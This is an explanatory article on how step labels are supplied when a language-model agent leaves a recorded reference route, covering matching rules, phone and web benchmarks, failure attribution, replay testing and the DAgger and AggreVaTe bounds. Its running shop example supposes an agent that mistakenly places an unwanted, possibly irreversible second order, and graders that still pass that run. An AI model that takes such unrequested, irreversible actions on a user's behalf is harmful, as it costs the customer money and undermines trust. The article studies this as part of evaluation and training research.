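# Labeling an agent's steps after it leaves the reference trajectory

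## What is a step label, and why is it missing off the reference route?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as clicks, keystrokes or shell commands, and receives the results as input to its next choice. Developers often train and grade such agents against a reference trajectory, which is a recorded run, usually a person's, that completed the task. The recording provides a step label, or supervision for that one step, for every screen the person passed through, but none for screens the person never reached. Agents often end up on such screens, because a single wrong press, or a sensible one the person did not choose, can lead there. A state that does not occur in the reference trajectory is called an off-reference state, and training or grading an agent there requires a label from another source.

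Suppose a customer on a shop's website wants to change the delivery address on an existing order. In the reference trajectory, a person opens the list of orders, opens the order, presses Edit, types the new address and saves. Five steps is an ordinary length for such recordings. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 5.1 steps for its own collection of 16,080 demonstrations on Chinese Android apps, and 5.5 for AndroidControl, an English-language collection of similar size.

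Two agents attempt the same task and leave this route. In Run A, the agent types the order number into the search box, opens the order from the results, presses Edit, types the address and saves. In Run B, the agent opens the list and the order as the person did, but presses "Reorder" by mistake and goes Back before pressing Edit, typing the address and saving. Run B has two versions. In one, "Reorder" only opens a form, and Back closes it. In the other, "Reorder" immediately places a second order.

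### A run and its states

The notation in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) fits all of these runs. The agent starts from a prompt x. At turn t it produces an action aₜ, which may contain reasoning as well as a tool call. The environment executes the action and returns an observation oₜ, such as a web page or a test log. The run ends when the agent emits a finish action or reaches the turn limit. A rollout is one such run, from a given state until it stops.

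A verifier then gives the rollout a 1 if it solved the task and a 0 if it did not. This is an outcome check, which tests the final result and ignores the route. For a coding agent, the check can run unit tests on the finished patch. For the shop, it could query the database for the order's delivery address.

The state is whatever the agent's next choice depends on. A program that plays noughts and crosses needs only the current board. For a language-model agent, Li and colleagues define the state as the whole interaction so far:

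sₜ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

Two agents on the same screen can be in different states because a model's earlier output is part of its later input. After pressing Back in Run B, the agent sees the order page again, as in the recording, but its context now also includes the press on Reorder and any reasoning that led to it. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe this difference in *UI-S1*, a method for training phone agents on recordings. A history rebuilt from a demonstration contains the demonstrator's screens and actions, while a deployed agent's history contains its own actions and thoughts. The researchers blame this mismatch for much of the failure of agents trained purely on recordings.

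The screen also shows only part of the environment's state. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), separates what the agent observes from what is hidden from it, including files, databases and network state. The second order in Run B is hidden in this sense because the order page can look exactly as it did before once the agent has gone Back.

If a state includes the full history, nearly every state an agent reaches is off-reference, since hardly any agent reproduces a demonstrator's run exactly. Graders therefore tend to check only whether the current screen appears in the recording. *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents for older adults, does this explicitly. It records several valid runs of a task, identifies equivalent screens by their interface signatures and anchor texts, and merges the runs into one graph.

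### Target actions and scores

A step label can be a target action or a score. A target action specifies what to do in a given state, such as pressing Edit on the order page. A score rates the action the agent took, such as 0 for pressing Reorder. A score carries less information, since a 0 for Reorder doesn't show whether Edit, Back or the account menu would have been right. Comparing the agent's action with a target action gives a score, but finding a target action from scores requires scoring several alternatives in the same state and picking the best.

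Target actions are the material of behavior cloning, supervised training on the demonstrator's actions at the states the demonstrator visited. The model in training is the student, and whoever supplies its labels (a person, a program or another model) is the teacher. Li and colleagues fit behavior cloning and several rival methods into one formula, in which training raises the average of

w(s, a) · log π(a | s)

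where π(a | s) is the probability that the student gives action a in state s, and w is a weight. In behavior cloning the states and the actions both come from the teacher's runs, and w is always 1. In the usual form of reinforcement learning both come from the student's own rollouts, and w is the advantage: how much better the action is, in expected final reward, than the student's average action in that state. Data collected by running the current student are called on-policy. The formula makes it plain that whose states to train on and whose labels to use are separate choices. Li and colleagues' own method mixes them, with states from runs that student and teacher share and target actions from the teacher.

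Scores can come from people too. For *GUI-Shepherd* (2025), annotators marked steps from agents' live rollouts and existing recordings as correct or incorrect. Marking Run B's press of Reorder this way would give it a step label, even though nobody had written down what to press instead.

### How a recording becomes labels

A developer gets labels from a demonstration by cutting it into steps. Each step pairs the history up to that point with the action the person took next, so the shop recording gives five pairs. Behavior cloning needs only these pairs, since the recorded action is the target. Scoring also needs a matching rule, which defines when the agent's action counts as the same as the recorded one.

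Under Qu and colleagues' rule, which is typical, the agent gets one point if the type of action (click, scroll, type) is right and a second if the details are right too. A click must land inside the box that annotators drew around the target, a scroll must go in the recorded direction, and typed text must match the recorded text exactly. Lu and colleagues instead give 0.1 for a well-formed answer, 0.4 for the action type and 0.5 for an exact match.

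Tolerances vary, even within one paper. *ElderBench* allows clicks to miss by 50 pixels and accepts approximate text, so an agent that types "Mill Ln" for "Mill Lane" could pass there and fail under Qu and colleagues' rule. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) uses two standards for the same click. Its grounding measure accepts any point within 14% of the screen's width from the target, while its step success rate requires a point inside the target element. If Reorder is close enough to Edit on a phone screen, pressing Reorder could satisfy the grounding measure.

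In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the score under this kind of rule as 1 if the agent's action equals the single demonstrated action for that state, and 0 otherwise. They treat a 1 as reliable and a 0 as ambiguous, because a state may allow other valid actions. Their bound linking step matches to task success also assumes that the agent never reaches a state absent from the demonstrations, an assumption that fails in both Run A and Run B.

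### What a matching rule does at the first mismatch

Many graders give the mismatched step a zero and continue through the recording. They show the agent the next recorded screen with the recorded history, as though it had done what the person did. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes every score conditional on the agent staying on the reference trajectory. They also offer a variant that keeps the agent's own reasoning in the history where its action matched and returns to the recorded history where it did not. In both versions, the mismatched action is never carried out, so the agent never reaches a state off the reference trajectory.

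Another response is to stop the run at the first action that doesn't match the reference. Lu and colleagues' set-up provides the next recorded screen only after a match. Their measure, Semi-Online Performance, keeps the agent's own history and reports the fraction of the reference steps completed before the first mismatch.

The grader can also let the agent run freely in a live environment and compare the whole run with the recording afterwards. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* documents the strictest form, which scores a run 1 if it makes the same tool calls in the same order and 0 otherwise. The scorer that MLflow's *Google ADK* page describes can also accept extra calls between the expected ones, or the expected calls in any order. *PACT* (2026), a training method for tool-using agents, matches the agent's calls to those in a fixed reference list, starting with the most similar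 pair and using each call at most once. All of these methods still judge the agent by recorded steps in situations the recording never contained. In Run B, comparing by position would match Back with typing the address, and Edit with Save.

The example shows how much the responses can differ. Suppose each action counts as one tool call and the agent takes the recorded action except in the departures described.

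| Run | Zero, then continue on the recording | Stop at first mismatch | Free run, expected calls in order, extras allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: search box | 4 of 5 steps | 0 of 5 steps | Fail: the order list was never opened |
| B: Reorder opens a form | 4 of 5 steps | 2 of 5 steps | Pass |
| B: Reorder places an order | 4 of 5 steps | 2 of 5 steps | Pass |

Run A changes the address and does no harm, yet it gets the lowest mark in two of the columns. Run B has a harmless version and a version that buys something, and none of the columns distinguishes them. In the first two columns, the grader never executes the press on Reorder, and in the last column, the press counts only as an extra call.

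The gap between the responses is large with real agents. Lu and colleagues report that two open phone agents, AgentCPM-GUI-8B and UI-TARS-7B, score nearly the same when each AndroidControl step counts separately, with 69.2% and 72.5% of steps correct. When the run stops at the first mismatch, they complete on average 17.1% and 28.1% of the route. On AndroidWorld, a live test with 116 tasks, they succeed on 16.4% and 33.0%. Across the models compared, the stopping measure tracked AndroidWorld success much more closely than the step-by-step score did (R² of 0.934 against 0.470). But the stopping measure also keeps the agent's own history, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement in R² comes from stopping.

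Stopping also gives an agent that would have recovered no chance to do so. *UItron* (2025) reports that the same models did better in live tests on Chinese apps than in offline ones, where any failed step fails the task, and attributes the difference to the chance to correct errors in a live environment.

### Where the labels run out

In Run A, the start page has the label "open the order list". The agent's search doesn't match it, but that alone doesn't settle whether the search is an error. The search-results page has no label because the person never saw one. The agent then opens the order and returns to a recorded screen. If the grader only needs to recognize the page, it can use Edit, type and Save as target actions again, so only the search-results step lacks a label. If it requires an identical history, the rest of the run has no labels.

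In the version of Run B with the form, the order page has the label Edit, so the agent's Reorder scores zero. The form has no label, and nothing in the recording corresponds to pressing Back. Once the agent presses Back, the order page returns and the recorded steps apply again, because the shop's records haven't changed.

In the other version, the agent also returns to a familiar page, but comparing screens is misleading here. The comparison would give Edit as the target action, followed by the address and Save, and an agent that followed these labels would finish with the right address and an unwanted second order. The agent should instead cancel the second order, or at least tell the customer about it, but no recorded step covers either action. Cancelling may not even be possible, since Hu and colleagues list unintended purchases among the errors that can be irreversible when an agent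 explores a live interface. An outcome check that queries only the delivery address would still pass this run, while one that also counts the customer's orders would fail it.

A missing label can be supplied in four ways. A program with access to the environment's hidden condition and rules can sometimes compute the right next step. A teacher that is stronger or better informed than the student can provide a target action or a score for the state the student has reached. The training procedure can return the agent to the recorded route, where the existing labels apply again. It can also let the agent continue to the end, check the outcome, and use the result to estimate how good the earlier steps were.

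## When is leaving the reference route an error?

Before supplying a missing label, a trainer or grader has to decide whether the agent did anything wrong. An action that differs from the recorded one can have the same effect, as when the person taps an app's own Back arrow and the agent uses the phone's Back button. It can also start another route to the goal, like the search in Run A, or be a mistake, like the press on Reorder in Run B. Equivalent actions and alternative routes are benign deviations, and mistakes are harmful ones. Exact matching gives all of them a zero, so the trainer or grader needs other tests to tell them apart.

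### Actions with the same effect

Two actions are equivalent in a given state if they lead to the same next state. The direct test is to run each one from that state and compare the results, including records that the screen doesn't show. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test for agents whose actions are short programs, comparing the code and the results of running it. A grader with only screenshots can't run the agent's action, so it has to compare the actions themselves.

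*Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 715,142 recorded phone episodes, gives a rule for deciding whether two actions match. Two taps match if they land within 14% of the screen from each other, or if both land inside the same detected element's box after the grader enlarges it to 240% of its size. Two scrolls match if both are vertical or both are horizontal, so scrolling up matches scrolling down.

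To check the rule, human judges assessed live runs by an agent trained with behavior cloning, with an average of 86.5 episodes per data split. They passed a run only if every action was correct and the agent reached the goal. More runs passed under human judgment than under the rule that every action must match the recording, so the researchers treat the automatic figure as a lower bound. One cause of the gap is the pair of Back buttons, which the rule treats as different actions because they are in different places. The bound holds for the averages they measured, but the rule can still pass an individual run that contains an error, because its tolerance is loose enough to accept a tap on the wrong button.

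### Routes that rejoin the recording

Run A fails the equivalence test because a page of search results is not the order list. A grader can instead check whether the agent returns to a state from which a recording shows how to finish. The merged graph in *ElderBench* makes this check possible offline. An agent passes if its actions lead to the graph's final node and it then declares the task finished. Run A would pass if any annotator had also searched for the order, and fail otherwise.

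*WebCanvas* (2024) had already dropped most of the route from the comparison. It scores web agents on key nodes, the steps that every successful route must include, such as reaching a certain page or filling in a form. The grader recognizes them by the page's URL or, if that doesn't work, by an element on the page. In the shop, saving the new address would be a key node, but opening the order list would not. Run A gets full marks, but so do both versions of Run B, because key nodes don't check for actions the agent must avoid. Checking whether the agent rejoins the route has the same weakness if the grader compares screens but not the shop's records.

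### Falls in the chance of success

A mistake lowers the agent's chance of completing the task. If the outcome check returns 0 or 1, this chance is the value of the state, V(s), for a given agent. A tester can estimate V(s) by restoring the state, letting the agent continue several times and counting the successes. A step from s to s′ is harmful if V(s′) is clearly lower than V(s).

| Departure | Same effect as the recorded action? | Rejoins a recorded state? | Does the chance of success fall? |
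|---|---|---|---|
| A: search box | No | Yes, at the order page | Little or not at all |
| B: Reorder opens a form | No | Yes, after Back | Slightly, since the agent might submit the form |
| B: Reorder places an order | No | The screen does, the records don't | To zero, if nobody can cancel the order |

The last answer depends on having an outcome check that counts the customer's orders. Outcome checks can also be wrong. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two annotators agreed that test scripts had wrongly failed 34 desktop runs.

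The result also depends on how capable the agent is. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on 334 mathematics problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. The model succeeded in 0.0726% of continuations started just before its first wrong step and 0.0713% of those started just after it. The wrong step seems to have done almost no damage, but only because the model would nearly always have failed anyway. Replacing that step with a corrected one raised the success rate to 1.56%. For a weak agent, then, comparing the step with a good alternative is more informative than comparing the chances of success before and after it.

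*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) uses a test that doesn't depend on the agent's ability. The test is applied to τ-bench, which simulates airline and retail customer service and judges success by the final state of the database. A program looks for the agent's earliest change to the database after which the reference actions can no longer produce the right final state. In Run B, it would flag the press that places a second order but not the press that opens a form. Only 66 of 596 failed runs contained such a change (about 2% in retail and nearly 40% in airline). In most of the others, the agent stopped while the goal was still within reach.

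### How often graders reject valid steps

*MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) counts the valid actions that a single recording leaves out. The researchers took 508 phone tasks from existing datasets, covering 4,173 screens. Two language models proposed further actions for each screen, and 27 non-experts added missing actions and removed wrong ones. Three annotators checked each screen and decided by majority vote. Screens had 2.95 valid actions on average, from which the researchers infer that a single-path grader has up to a 66% chance of penalizing a valid action. That figure assumes that agents choose evenly among the valid actions, but an agent may well prefer the same action that people do.

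They also measured the effect on whole tasks. An agent built on GPT-4.1 attempted 105 tasks from AndroidWorld, and human judges who reviewed its live runs passed 32.3% of them. A grader that accepted only one action per step put the success rate at 16.2%, about half the judges' figure. Accepting any of the annotated actions raised it to 34.0%, and AndroidWorld's live checks gave 30.6%.

Im and colleagues report 94.72% agreement between the multi-action grader and human judges. That number matches the relative gap between the two overall success rates, so it doesn't show that the grader and the judges agreed on individual tasks. On the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens, the grader passed 47.9% and the judges passed 17.4%. After each valid action, the grader moves the agent along the recorded route, which is usually the shortest, so an agent that chooses a longer route never has to complete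 it. The grader also can't assess recovery.

*OpenCUA* (2025) also lists several valid actions per step by hand, for 100 desktop tasks. Without such lists, training can raise the matching score while making the agent worse. Yang and colleagues show this in *GUI-Libra* with a state that has one demonstrated action, one equally good alternative and one bad action. Suppose an agent picks the demonstrated action 60% of the time and the alternative 40%. After training, it picks the demonstrated action 70% of the time and the bad one 30%. Its matching score rises from 0.6 to 0.7, but its chance of taking a valid step falls from 1 to 0.7.

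Asking a language model whether a step is right may not solve this. When Im and colleagues had GPT-4.1 review its own proposed actions, only 52.94% of the actions it flagged were wrong. The reviews led the agent to correct 80 wrong actions and change 127 right ones.

### Finding the first harmful step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error in a failed run as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures of systems in which several language-model agents work together. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the failures by reading the logs, without rerunning anything, and were at first unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

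The researchers then had GPT-4o search each log for the mistake in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading step by step and stopping at the first mistake it identified, or repeatedly picking the half of the log more likely to contain the mistake. The table gives the percentage of runs in which it named the right step, with and without being given the correct final answer.

| Method | Short runs, answer known | Short runs, answer unknown | Long runs, answer known | Long runs, answer unknown |
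|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Whole log | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 25.5 | 15.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Halving | 24.0 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The short runs have at most 10 steps and the long ones between 5 and 130. Without the answer, every method did worse than chance on the short runs, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on the longest runs. Repeatedly halving a run takes fewer judgments than reading it step by step, but the search can't recover from a wrong choice. A run of 128 steps takes seven choices, and a judge that gets each one right 80% of the time would reach the right step in about 21% of runs.

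On the long runs, reading the whole log came within five steps of the error 43.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for reading step by step. Reading the whole log is also better for identifying the responsible agent than the exact step. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the responsible agent in 59.77% of the long runs and the right step in 6.90%.

Accuracy is much higher on later benchmarks, though they use different runs. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested judges on 311 runs of a text-game agent, each with 30 steps and one error that the benchmark's developers had planted. GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of the errors, Claude Sonnet 5 found 57.2% and o3 found 56.3%. But a simple word-counting classifier that looked at each step on its own found all of them, so the planted errors must have been recognizable by their wording. Judges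 fine-tuned on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error.

Failures that agents produced by themselves are a fairer test. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found 54.5% of 55 such failures from another benchmark, and a similar classifier found 20.0%.

The position of the labels can also inflate scores. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. When an agent had merely stopped too soon, the convention was to label the point where it gave up, which is necessarily near the end. On failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance.

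### Testing a replacement action

Replaying a run puts a suspected error to the test. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restore a simulated back office to its exact state before step t, substitute another action a′, and let the same agent carry on. They score the substitution as

repair(t, a′) = success rate after a′ − success rate after the original action aₜ

with five continuations for each rate. The subtraction matters because an agent may succeed on a second try without any help. When the researchers replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, 27.7% of continuations succeeded.

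Thirteen models each diagnosed 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps. Grok 4.7 improved the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points, though none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. The researchers also ranked the models by how often they chose the same step as most of the others. GPT-6 Astra ranked first for agreement but eighth for improving the success rate, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.43.

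In one run, changing a single action at either step 34 or step 43 could make the run succeed. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and only its email at step 43 failed the outcome check. Seven models rewrote the email, after which all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five with the original. Another model changed a correct refund at step 42, and success fell from three in five to none. Two others had the agent look up an order it hadn't read at step 34, which raised success from none to three in five.

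Replay can blame the wrong step when the tester resamples a step instead of choosing a replacement. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that the later steps are then resampled too. If an agent goes wrong at step 9 half the time, rerunning from an irrelevant step 2 will often turn failure into success, and step 2 will look like the cause. Failures that need two mistakes are also hard to attribute. Suppose the agent mistypes the house number and then skips a confirmation page that would have revealed the error. Fixing either step makes the run succeed, so each looks fully responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* divides the blame using the Shapley value, which averages a step's effect over every combination of the other steps and, in this example, assigns half to each mistake.

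A live shop can't be restored to an earlier state, so many methods ask a model to predict what a correction would have changed. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a model assess whether a minimal correction would have prevented the failure. The model's answer depends partly on its instructions. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tells its judge that early exploration is often normal, and that a repeated mistake belongs to the step that introduced it. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) considers whether the agent later corrected a step, and breaks ties in favor of the first point that blocks recovery. If an agent chooses a poor plan at step 5 and makes it irreversible at step 20, those steps could get different labels under each set of instructions.

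### What a misplaced label does

Suppose a judge examines the version of Run B with a second order and marks Save, the last step, as the mistake. A trainer who treats everything before the marked step as correct will then teach the student to press Reorder. If the judge instead marks opening the order, training will discourage a correct step that both the recording and Run A include. Being within five steps of the mistake may be good enough for a developer debugging by hand, but Run B has only seven steps and the mistake is the third, so any answer would meet that standard.

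Penalizing the whole run instead of locating the error is no safer. In the failed mathematics attempts that Yang, Bai and colleagues examined, more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step. Penalizing every step of such an attempt punishes at least 50 steps that came before any mistake.

A trainer can filter the labels by keeping a correction only if the agent then succeeds, as Lyu and colleagues do when a teacher corrects a student's first error. This removes many bad corrections, but the agent might have succeeded on a second try without the correction, and a successful repair doesn't prove that the earlier steps were sound. *ReCast* (2026), which labels only the earliest decisive error, warns that the remaining steps may also contain errors. In the compensation run, a trainer who accepted the repair at step 43 would keep step 34 as a correct example. The replays can't show whether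 the agent's original action there was a mistake or whether that was just a good moment to look something up.

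## Why do errors compound, and how does expert relabeling limit them?

Covariate shift is the difference between the states in an agent's training data and the states the trained agent reaches by itself. It lets errors compound after behavior cloning, because one mistake can lead to a state the training data doesn't cover, where another mistake is more likely. The shop recording doesn't include the reorder form in Run B, so a student cloned from it isn't trained on what to do there. If the student is a pretrained language model, it may well press Back anyway, but the cloning didn't teach it to.

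### How a small error rate grows over a long run

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the guarantee for behavior cloning worsens with the square of the run's length. Suppose a run has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, J(π) is its expected total cost over the run, and π* is the policy of the teacher, which the imitation-learning literature calls an expert. Suppose also that the student's action differs from the teacher's in a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits.

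1. Until its first mistake, the student has done exactly what the teacher would have done, so it is still in a state the teacher visits. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, its error rate on the teacher's states at that step.
2. After the mistake, the student may be somewhere the teacher never went, and a low error rate on the teacher's states guarantees nothing there. In the worst case, the mistaken step and every later one cost 1 each, which adds up to T − t + 1 and so to no more than T.
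3. Multiplying the chance by the cost and summing over all the steps gives at most T(ε₁ + … + ε_T). The εₜ average ε, so their sum is Tε and the total is T²ε.

The result is the bound

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

With ε = 0.01 and T = 30, the student has a 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74% chance of making no mistakes. The bound allows 9 units of extra cost out of a possible 30. It is loose because it counts a full 30 steps of cost even for a mistake near the end. The table compares the bound with two exact calculations, which assume that the student has an independent 1% chance of a mistake at each step until it leaves the route.

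| Steps in the run | Chance of no mistake | Expected cost if each mistake costs only its own step | Expected cost if the first mistake ruins every later step | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 74% | 0.3 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 60 | 55% | 0.6 | 15.2 | 36 |

Doubling the run from 30 steps to 60 doubles the cost of isolated mistakes but multiplies the cost of compounding ones by 3.6.

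No better bound of this kind is possible without further assumptions. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cite a sequence-prediction problem in which a student with error rate ε can expect this many mistakes:

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε + 1/2

A student can predict a row of T identical bits by copying its own previous prediction, with a small probability ε of accidentally flipping the bit. After one flip, every prediction is wrong until a second flip corrects it, so the number of mistakes again grows in proportion to T²ε. With a 1% flip rate and 30 bits, the student makes 3.9 mistakes on average, compared with 0.3 if it were shown the correct previous bit each time.

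### DAgger

More demonstrations of the same kind leave this problem in place, since a competent teacher rarely visits the states where the student gets lost. Ross and colleagues proposed sending the student there and asking the teacher what to do. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), starts with an empty dataset D and any student π̂₁, and repeats the following round N times:

1. Form the mixture policy πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ, where βᵢ is a probability.
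2. Run πᵢ in the environment to collect runs of T steps.
3. Ask the teacher for its action π*(s) at every state s that these runs visited.
4. Add all the pairs (s, π*(s)) to D, keeping the pairs from earlier rounds.
5. Train the next student, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D.

At the end, the developer keeps whichever student does best in validation.

The mixture in the first line works one step at a time. In the loop that *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes, the student proposes an action, a random selector picks either that action or the teacher's, and the environment executes the selected action. The dataset records the teacher's action in both cases. Developers usually set β₁ = 1, which makes the first round ordinary behavior cloning. They can then set β to 0 or shrink it each round, for instance by half. Some help from the teacher keeps a poor early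 student from filling the dataset with states that later students will never reach. But the selector acts at every step, so even a little help changes the runs a lot. With β = 0.1, the selector picks the student's action at every step in only 4% of 30-step runs.

Suppose the shop's student presses Reorder in the second round, gets the form, and completes the rest of Run B. The teacher labels all seven states. It labels the order page where the student pressed Reorder with Edit, so the student's mistake never becomes a training target. It labels the form with Back, a target no recording could have supplied. The remaining labels match the recorded actions, but the agent's history now includes the detour. Li and colleagues have since adapted DAgger to coding agents.

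### Why the rounds settle down

It isn't obvious that this process improves the student, because each new student visits different states from the one before, so the training data are always slightly out of date. Ross and colleagues' proof handles this by treating the rounds as a prediction game in which each round's student must commit to a policy before seeing the states it will be tested on.

Let ℓᵢ(π) be the loss of policy π on the states visited in round i, which measures its disagreement with the teacher. The student π̂ᵢ suffers ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ). After N rounds, its average regret is the average of these losses minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight:

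(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) − min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π) ≤ γ_N

A learning method is no-regret if γ_N goes to zero as N grows. Training each student on all the data so far means choosing the policy that would have done best up to now. This strategy, called Follow-The-Leader, is no-regret when the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means it curves upwards around a single minimum.

Now take β = 0 after the first round, so that each student collects its own states. Then ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) is the student's loss on exactly the states it reaches by itself. Write ε_N for the average loss of the best policy in hindsight. The students' average loss on their own states is at most ε_N + γ_N, and at least one of them must do no worse than the average. If one policy could have kept its loss to 1% on all the collected states, and average regret has fallen to half a percentage point, then some student in the sequence has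 a loss of at most 1.5% on its own states. (The first round, which the teacher controls, adds an error that becomes negligible over many rounds.)

Continued help from the teacher adds another error, because the mixture of teacher and student reaches different states from the student alone. Their state distributions differ by at most 2Tβᵢ, so the proof requires the average β to go to zero. If each round collects unlimited data, the number of rounds required is roughly proportional to T. With only a few runs per round, the general version of the proof requires on the order of T² rounds.

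Two of the proof's conditions are hard for a language model to meet. First, the loss must be strongly convex in the model's weights. A neural network's loss is not, so the theorem doesn't cover neural networks. Second, ε_N must be small, which requires that some available student can imitate the teacher across all the collected states, including the strange ones that early students reached. The proof is therefore a good reason to try relabeling with language-model agents, but it doesn't guarantee that relabeling will work.

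### What one wrong action can cost

A low error rate on the student's own states still has to be translated into a low cost for the task. Ross and colleagues do this by changing, one step at a time, when the teacher takes over. Compare a run in which the student acts for t steps and the teacher finishes with a run in which the teacher takes over one step earlier. The two differ only in who acts at step t. If student and teacher would do the same thing there, the expected costs are equal. If not, the student's choice adds at most u, the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost when the teacher acts from then on:

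u ≥ Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π*(s)) for every action a and every state s that the student reaches

Here Q*(s, a) is the teacher's cost-to-go, which is the expected cost of taking action a in state s and letting the teacher finish. Summing the differences from a run that is all the teacher's to one that is all the student's gives

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate on the student's own states, unlike in the cloning bound. The DAgger bound replaces ε with ε_N and adds a small constant.

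The value of u depends on the environment and on how well the teacher can repair mistakes. Suppose each step of the shop task costs 1, and a run that can no longer succeed keeps adding cost until it reaches the limit of 30 steps. From the order page, the teacher needs three more steps (Edit, type and save). If pressing Reorder opens a form, the mistake adds two steps, the press itself and Back. If that's the worst possible mistake, u is 2 and the bound on extra cost is 2 × 30 × 0.01 = 0.6. If Reorder instead places an order that nobody can cancel, the run adds cost for all 28 remaining steps instead of three. Then u is at least 25 and the bound rises to at least 7.5, close to the bound of 9 for behavior cloning with the same ε.

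In general, u can be as large as T, which makes uTε equal to T²ε again. The teacher's labels after such a mistake may still be useful, for example by teaching the agent to tell the customer about the second order. But the order remains in place, so no later label can reduce the harm already done. Relabeling can prevent the mistake only by making Edit more likely on the order page, and the original recording already had a label for that page.

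### Driving, Super Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In the first game, Super Tux Kart, students learned from a human driver to steer around a racetrack floating in space. The students were linear controllers, which compute the steering angle as a weighted sum of the colors in a shrunken game image. The experiment ran for 20 rounds, each collecting one lap, or about 1,000 labeled images. Students trained only on the human's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were nearly identical and showed no recoveries. With SMILe, an earlier method that gradually replaces the teacher with a random mixture of students, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and didn't fall at all after 15.

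In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of any action. Students saw only features of the image and their recent actions. Cloned students tended to get Mario stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so they had no example of what to do when standing right next to one. DAgger's students reached this position during training and learned to get out of it. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, they travelled an average of 2,980 units when the teacher acted only in the first round, and 3,030 when β halved each round. The researchers suggest that the planner's occasional actions freed Mario and made the data more varied. When β shrank by only 10% per round, the student did worse and was still improving when training stopped.

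The handwriting task tested the same idea in a setting where errors had much milder consequences. Students read words one letter at a time, using each letter's image and their own guess at the previous letter. The dataset contained about 6,600 words and 52,000 letters. Each run used nine tenths of it for training and held out the rest for testing.

| Training | Letters read correctly |
|---|---|
| Each letter on its own | 82% |
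| With the previous letter, always correct in training | 83.6% |
| DAgger, with the student's own previous guess | 85.5% |

In this letter-recognition task, a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, and the next image still shows the next letter. This makes mistakes easy to recover from, which probably explains why SEARN, an older method that was unstable in the Mario game, did about as well as DAgger.

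### Labeling actions with their cost

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad, so it can favor the worse student. Suppose one student drives straight off a cliff. It disagrees with the teacher once, then agrees perfectly, because the teacher could also only go straight on after leaving the edge. Another student stays on the road but steers slightly differently from the teacher three times, so it has more disagreements. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) uses this example to motivate AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), which labels an action with the teacher's cost-to-go.

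To collect one label, AggreVaTe picks a random time t and runs the current student up to that point. It then tries an action, chosen at random in the simplest version, and hands control to the teacher for the rest of the run. The label is the total cost from time t onwards. The algorithm adds the state, time, action and cost to the dataset, then trains the next student to choose actions with a low predicted cost. As in DAgger, it keeps the data from earlier rounds.

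On the shop's order page, with the same costs as before, the labels would look like this:

| Action on the order page | DAgger's judgment | AggreVaTe's label |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Matches the target | 3 |
| Reorder, which opens a form | Doesn't match | 5 |
| Reorder, which places a permanent order | Doesn't match | 28 |

A student that can't avoid all mistakes can learn from the last column which ones to avoid first. After many rounds, the student's expected cost exceeds the teacher's by at most T × ε_class, where ε_class is the average gap in cost-to-go between the choices of the best available student and the best action in each state. This bound weights each mistake by how much it increases the cost-to-go, while DAgger's bound uses the same value, u, for every mistake.

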